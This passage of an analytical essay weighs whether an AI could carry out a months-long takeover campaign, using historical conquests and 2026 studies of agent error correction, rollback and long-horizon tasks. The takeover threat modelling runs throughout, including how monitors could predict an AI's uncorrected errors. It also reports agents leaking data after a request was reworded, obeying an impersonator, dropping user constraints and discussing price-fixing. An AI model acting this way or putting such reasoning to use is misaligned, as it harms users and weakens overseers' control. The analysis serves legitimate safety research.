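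Insurgents usually start from a much weaker position than generals, so this comparison doesn't show that correction is useless. They may win as often as they do partly because they can lose a battle, hide and try something else. Connable and Libicki found that insurgents benefited greatly from safe refuges and foreign sponsors, much as Cortés benefited from Tlaxcala and his ships. But governments learn too, and their chances improved slightly as a conflict went on. The true success rate for insurgents is probably lower than 36%, since lists of insurgencies tend to leave out those that governments crushed before they grew.

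An AI campaign lasting several months would be much longer than a coup and much shorter than most insurgencies. It would have time to correct technical mistakes. But if its success depended on whom officials or soldiers decided to obey, it could still fail as suddenly as a coup, because one visible setback might change all their minds at once.

### Human allies and informed defenders

Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover might look more like a war between two groups of humans than a war between humans and robots. One group would have AI advisers that gradually became its real rulers. This is the closest parallel to the conquest of Mexico. It would give an AI the kind of support that let Cortés survive his failures, but the AI would depend on people who could withdraw that support.

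Tlaxcala's leaders had reasons to think they could use the Spaniards. Carballo explains that people in the region's cities were accustomed to conquerors who demanded tribute but left local rulers in place, and they expected something similar from Spain. People today could make an equally reasonable mistake about an AI, but they could also learn from Tlaxcala's experience and from a large literature on how an AI might deceive its allies.

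That difference may matter a good deal, because Kokotajlo's explanation of the conquests depends on the invaders knowing more about such encounters than the defenders did. Japan had more warning before American warships arrived in 1853 to force open its ports. Dutch traders had told its government that the expedition was coming, and had kept Japan informed about foreign affairs for generations. Japan had to accept a humiliating treaty, but kept its independence and modernised within a few decades. It also had other advantages, including an opponent that wanted trade more than territory, so the case is only suggestive.

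## How well present AI agents correct their own errors

AI agents are language models that use tools to carry out tasks with many steps. They now do a great deal of ordinary work, and researchers have begun to count how often they correct their own mistakes. These counts are relevant to two of the contested premises: that an AI could usually tell when a step had gone wrong, and that it would replan well enough to fix it.

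### Half of the mistakes corrected

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count. Its dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,259 runs in which agents browsed the web, edited documents and spreadsheets, or worked across several programs. The agents made 1,403 errors and corrected 725 of them, or 52%, without help. In one run, an agent looking for a flight clicked on the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA". It noticed the mistake at the next step, and three steps later it reopened the airline's site to start the search again.

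Most corrections were about this quick, with a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, although the slowest took 78 and 48. When an agent visibly noticed its error, it usually did so within about a step, and the long delays came from trying to fix it. In 172 cases, the agent corrected an error without any sign of having noticed it. For example, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages for no reason, then choose the right product anyway. The controller with the wrong value of *a* also corrected errors it never diagnosed.

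Two language models first marked the errors independently, noting where each one began, where the agent recognised it, and what evidence on the screen or in the record would show that it was fixed. Three researchers then each checked every annotation. Where the two models' annotations differed, the researchers reviewed the whole run again together until they agreed. This method can find only errors that leave a trace. The records of the web tasks had no screenshots, which may partly explain why agents seemed to correct only 33% of errors there, against 55% on desktop tasks. Agents also had little time to fix errors made near the end of a run.

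Among the 727 runs with at least one error, agents completed the task in 60% of those where they corrected every error, 21% of those where they corrected none, and 18% of those where they corrected only some. Agents therefore failed 40% of the time even after fixing every error the annotators found. A run with only some errors corrected must contain at least two, while many of the other runs may contain just one, so the similar 21% and 18% rates don't show that a single leftover error does as much damage as several. Errors may also be easier to fix in easy tasks, which agents are more likely to complete anyway. Duan and colleagues only observed the agents, so their figures can't show how many tasks succeeded because of the corrections.

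After correcting one error, agents corrected 76% of later errors of the same type in the same run, but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that the agent reuses what it learned from the first correction. That may be so, and repeat corrections were usually at least as fast as the first, but the higher rate for repeats could also appear without any learning. Suppose that half of all errors are slips, which an agent fixes 90% of the time, and half are deep confusions, which it fixes 10% of the time. An error that the agent has just fixed was probably a slip, and so was the next error of that type. The agent would therefore fix 82% of these repeats. The 47.5% rate for other types is slightly below the 52% for all errors, so correcting one kind of mistake apparently did little to help an agent correct another.

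Agents have quickly become better at recovering from their errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in February 2025, made 588 errors in 304 desktop runs and corrected 46% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven months later, made 343 errors in 339 runs and corrected 66%. Uncorrected errors fell from about one per run to about one for every three runs. Newer models have superseded every model in ReInBench, so the best agents of late 2026 probably do better than any of these figures.

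Small models do much worse. Li and Cai (2026), in *ReflectPO*, had another model judge the work of Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on one good graphics card. Qwen3-8B corrected 19% of its faulty steps, and it fixed everything in only 14% of the runs that contained an error. These figures are only roughly comparable with ReInBench's because Li and Cai counted faulty steps rather than whole errors. They also mention an earlier test in which agents were worse at detecting and repairing their own errors than at recognising errors from elsewhere. That gives some support to titotal's worry about flawed equipment repairing itself, at least for the models in that test.

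### What it is worth to undo a mistake

Noticing an error doesn't remove its effects. An agent that deletes the wrong file can write itself a note not to do it again, but the file is still gone. In 2026 several groups built systems that let an agent restore an earlier state of the environment. Comparing agents with and without this ability gives a rough estimate of how much worse agents do when they can't undo their errors.

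In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) saved copies of the agent's files and working record at every decision. An agent that judged itself stuck could choose an earlier point, restore both copies, and continue with a note about what had gone wrong. They tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with five to twelve requirements. When an agent submitted its work, it learned only which requirement it had failed first. If it failed the same requirement five times in a row, the run ended.

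One task shows why returning to an earlier point can matter. The agent had to repair a software library for astronomical images while leaving six deliberately corrupt test files untouched. It fixed the library but then ran a tool with the wrong setting, which overwrote the corrupt files with valid ones. An agent that could not go back made new corrupt files, but their contents didn't match the originals, and it missed one requirement. An agent that could only restart from the beginning, with notes, failed all 26 attempts because each restart also discarded the finished repairs. The agent with the rewinding system made the same mistake, went back to just before it, kept its repairs and completed the task.

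The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on all 82 tasks.

| What the agent could restore | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing; it carried on from where it was | 62.2% |
| Files and working record, with notes on what went wrong | 87.8% |
| Files only, with notes | 65.9% |
| Working record only, with notes | 43.9% |
| Files and working record, without notes | 51.2% |

The comparison that Zhuang and colleagues stress exaggerates how much irreversibility reduces success. Success halved, from 87.8% to 43.9%, when they stopped restoring the files, but those agents still went back to an old record, so they lost track of changes they had made. An AI in a takeover campaign would be more like the agent in the first row, which could undo nothing but remembered what it had done. Success was 25.6 percentage points higher in the second row than in the first, a gap equal to about two-thirds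 of the first-row agent's failures.

Even this estimate is probably too high. Restoring only the files gained less than 4 points, so much of the full system's advantage came from also clearing away a confusing record. An agent that couldn't undo anything might get some of that benefit by writing itself a clean and accurate summary. But in the last row, agents that went back without keeping notes did worse than agents that never went back, presumably because they repeated their mistakes.

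*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison, using the language model DeepSeek-V3 in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. Without any recovery system, the agent completed 67.9% of tasks. Keeping notes on its failures raised this to 70.5%, restoring earlier states without notes raised it to 69.4%, and doing both raised it to 76.8%. Restoring earlier states therefore added about 6 percentage points for an agent that already learned from its failures.

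When a reviewing model checked the agent's progress at fixed intervals instead of adjusting the interval to the situation, the agent returned to earlier states more often but completed only 69.0% of tasks. With an older rollback method it completed 53.5%, far fewer than with no recovery system. An agent that goes back at the wrong moment loses good work. Yu and colleagues also had to separate lessons from claims about the present in their own system, since a note that a door is open becomes false once the door closes.

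Ye and colleagues also tested their agent from the Minesweeper experiment on three other sets of tasks. The ability to go back within one attempt raised its success as follows.

| Tasks | Without going back | Going back allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes | 76.6% | 87.5% |
| ScienceWorld | 56.7% | 62.0% |
| ALFWorld, simulated household chores | 92.7% | 94.0% |

The gain was largest in Sokoban, where a player who pushes a box into the wrong corner can never get it out. Most of the models that Ye and colleagues trained by other methods did slightly worse when they could go back, as the untrained model did in Minesweeper.

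These gains range from about 1 to 26 points, and two of the studies suggest that they grow with task length. Ye and colleagues measured a gain of 1.3 points on short tasks and 7.8 on long ones, and Zhuang and colleagues found little benefit on short tasks and much more on longer ones. A campaign would be far longer than any of these tasks, so irreversibility might hurt it more. But most stuck agents still failed when they were able to undo their changes. Zhuang and colleagues restarted 50 runs that had ended in repeated failure, each from the point where it had stopped. Agents that carried on completed 8% of the tasks, and agents that could undo everything they had done to the files completed 30%.

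That power is also limited to the agent's own workspace. The system cannot recall a request sent over the network or reverse what an outside service did in response, and a campaign would consist largely of such actions. Ye and colleagues warn that restoring a test environment is not the same as reversing the consequences of an action in the world.

### Where long tasks break

If agents fixed errors as fast as they made them, a longer task would take more time but wouldn't be much harder. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, tested this by lengthening tasks in stages. They measured a task's length by the fewest actions that would complete it, so an agent's extra actions didn't count. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

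As tasks got longer, agents' success held up fairly well at first and then dropped sharply. The drop came almost immediately on websites but at much greater task lengths with databases and operating systems, so no single number describes how long a task an agent can manage.

Wang, Bai and colleagues then had a language model sort the failures into seven types. On a sample of 40, its labels agreed well with a person's. Many of the failures began with a bad plan, often one made early that caused later steps to go wrong. In one example, an agent moving a database deletes the backup before it has finished copying the data, so it can't restore the database when the copying fails.

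In other failures, the agent stopped following an earlier instruction. For example, a user tells an agent never to touch the payment records, and much later it proposes changing them as part of a cleanup. A larger memory would not solve this problem, because the instruction is still in the text the model can see. In a takeover attempt that lasts months, an AI that stops following its own constraints may take a step it had decided was too dangerous. Wang and colleagues conclude that better models alone won't be enough and that agents need ways to check and repair their plans as they go. However, both models they tested date from 2025, and the models of late 2026 manage much longer tasks.

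### A simulated year of business

In the tests closest in length to a takeover campaign, an agent runs a small business for months of simulated time. The best known is Vending-Bench, in which the agent orders stock for a vending machine, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs published the first version in 2025. Every model they tested had some runs that collapsed because the agent misread a delivery date, forgot an order or turned to irrelevant activity, and the agent rarely recovered. In one run, an agent tried to restock the machine before its goods had arrived, decided that the business had failed, then mistook the continuing daily fee of $2 for a crime and reported it to the FBI.

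The second version lasts a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, it adds suppliers who try to cheat the agent and deliveries that arrive late or not at all, and each model's score is its average over five runs. Recent models do far better than the early ones. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a test in which three models ran competing machines on the same busy street for a year and could email each other under false names. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. So a strong agent can now keep a business going, and keep trying to make money, for a simulated year.

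An agent's final balance doesn't show how well it handled losses. Two agents could both finish the year with $5,000, one by growing steadily and the other by reaching $6,000, falling to $1,000 and recovering. So *AhaBench* (2026), a test based on Vending-Bench, also scores *drawdown*, the largest fall from any earlier peak, which is $5,000 for the second agent and zero for the first. Agents in the test have to deal with refunds, fraudulent messages and broken machines. At each decision, an agent sees the current state of the business and summaries of at most eight recent events, so it can learn from an old mistake only if the summaries or the state of the business still reflect the lesson. Its run ends if it loses $500 or goes 20 days without placing a successful order. The second rule stops runs in which the agent is no longer doing anything useful but hasn't gone bankrupt.

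A task's length alone doesn't make it a good test of whether an agent can change strategy. *MerchantBench* (2026) notes that an agent selling the same products to the same customers all year can succeed by repeating itself. The paper ran eight models through a total of 48 simulated years of online retail, and it describes even leading agents as often unable to stay coherent over long periods. A seller's decisions also keep affecting its stock and cash long afterward, as *AutoVend* (2026) observes, so an agent may have to trace a loss in June to an order it placed in April. Software tasks don't test this ability, because their error messages appear within seconds.

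In the competition with three machines, unlike in the other tests, each agent's best price depended on the others' prices. The models discussed fixing prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it. An agent that relied on the agreement would have had to notice the breach and respond. But the worst a rival could do was take customers, and people would try to do much worse to an AI that was seizing power.

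### Longer tasks and less help

The usual measure of how long a task AI agents can manage is the *time horizon*, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates from software tasks. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The two hours refer to the human's working time, not the model's, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR last updated *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, adding an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), there are only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

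METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the time horizon had been doubling about every 89 days since 2024. At that pace, it would take six doublings, or about a year and a half, to go from 16 hours to 1,000 hours, which is about six months of full-time work for one person. This is only an illustration, because the trend may change and a takeover would not be one person's software project. METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear measures of success, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

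METR also found that GPT-5, released in 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every try had an independent 50% chance of success, three tries would raise its success rate to 87.5%. If only the mixed third works that way, three tries raise it to just 62.5%. METR starts each run afresh, so an agent that remembered its failures could do better. Still, this supports the earlier suspicion that the retry formula overestimates how much retries help an AI whose failures come from something it doesn't understand.

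OpenAI's researchers give its agents messier tasks, and the company's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates the share that the agents completed unaided.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success of OpenAI's agents at least doubled in seven months, and it grew faster on longer tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks its researchers delegate. People learn what agents are good at and delegate more of it, but an AI attempting a takeover would have to do whatever task came next, even if it was bad at it.

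The agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, but only 35% of those to launch one and 25% of those to write code for systems that serve models to users. This resembles the gap in the robot experiments between seeing an error and knowing what to do about it, although these kinds of work also differ in other ways.

People still make many of the corrections. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI said in September that over the previous six months, more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix. An agent that believes it has finished has no reason to look for mistakes, so being better at fixing them would not help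 it with the ones it fails to notice.

An agent that succeeds 46% of the time is close to the coin-flipping AI, whose prospects depended mostly on the share of its failures that were fatal. Neither METR nor OpenAI measures that share. In their settings, a failed task wastes some time and money, and then someone assigns another task.

### Tests without an enemy

The people who build these tests take care to make them fair. Zhuang and colleagues checked that each of their 82 tasks could be solved without backtracking. They excluded tasks that depended on information the agent couldn't find, and made sure the feedback described what had gone wrong in terms the agent could observe. The agents also relied on an outside checker to alert them when they were making no progress. An AI attempting a takeover might be pursuing a goal it couldn't reach, and the people best able to explain what had gone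 wrong would have good reason not to.

These tests also have no opponent to take advantage of a mistake. In ReInBench, an uncorrected error stays as it is until the agent deals with it. If an opponent had a 5% chance at each step of noticing the error and making it permanent, an agent that took two steps to fix it would be too late about 10% of the time, and one that took 78 steps would be too late about 98% of the time.

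Opponents might also predict which errors an agent was likely to fix. Duan and colleagues built a program that does this from the task and at most five steps of the run, ending with the error. It picked out between 59% and 75% of the errors the agent would leave uncorrected, depending on the model. They meant it to help users decide when to step in, but a company watching for a misbehaving AI on its own computers could use it to decide where to look.

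There is a little evidence on how agents cope with people who work against them. Wang and colleagues discuss incidents from *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study of agents that handled email and other tasks in a live setting. One agent refused to "share" messages that contained sensitive data but sent them when asked to "forward" them. Another obeyed an attacker who pretended to be its owner through a new channel. A third refused a request several times, then gave in under sustained emotional pressure. In each case the attacker could try again after a refusal, and the agent's earlier good decisions did not protect it. These agents were trying to be helpful, which made them easier to exploit than an AI that expected opposition. But the incidents show that an AI's opponents can be the ones who make repeated attempts and learn from them.
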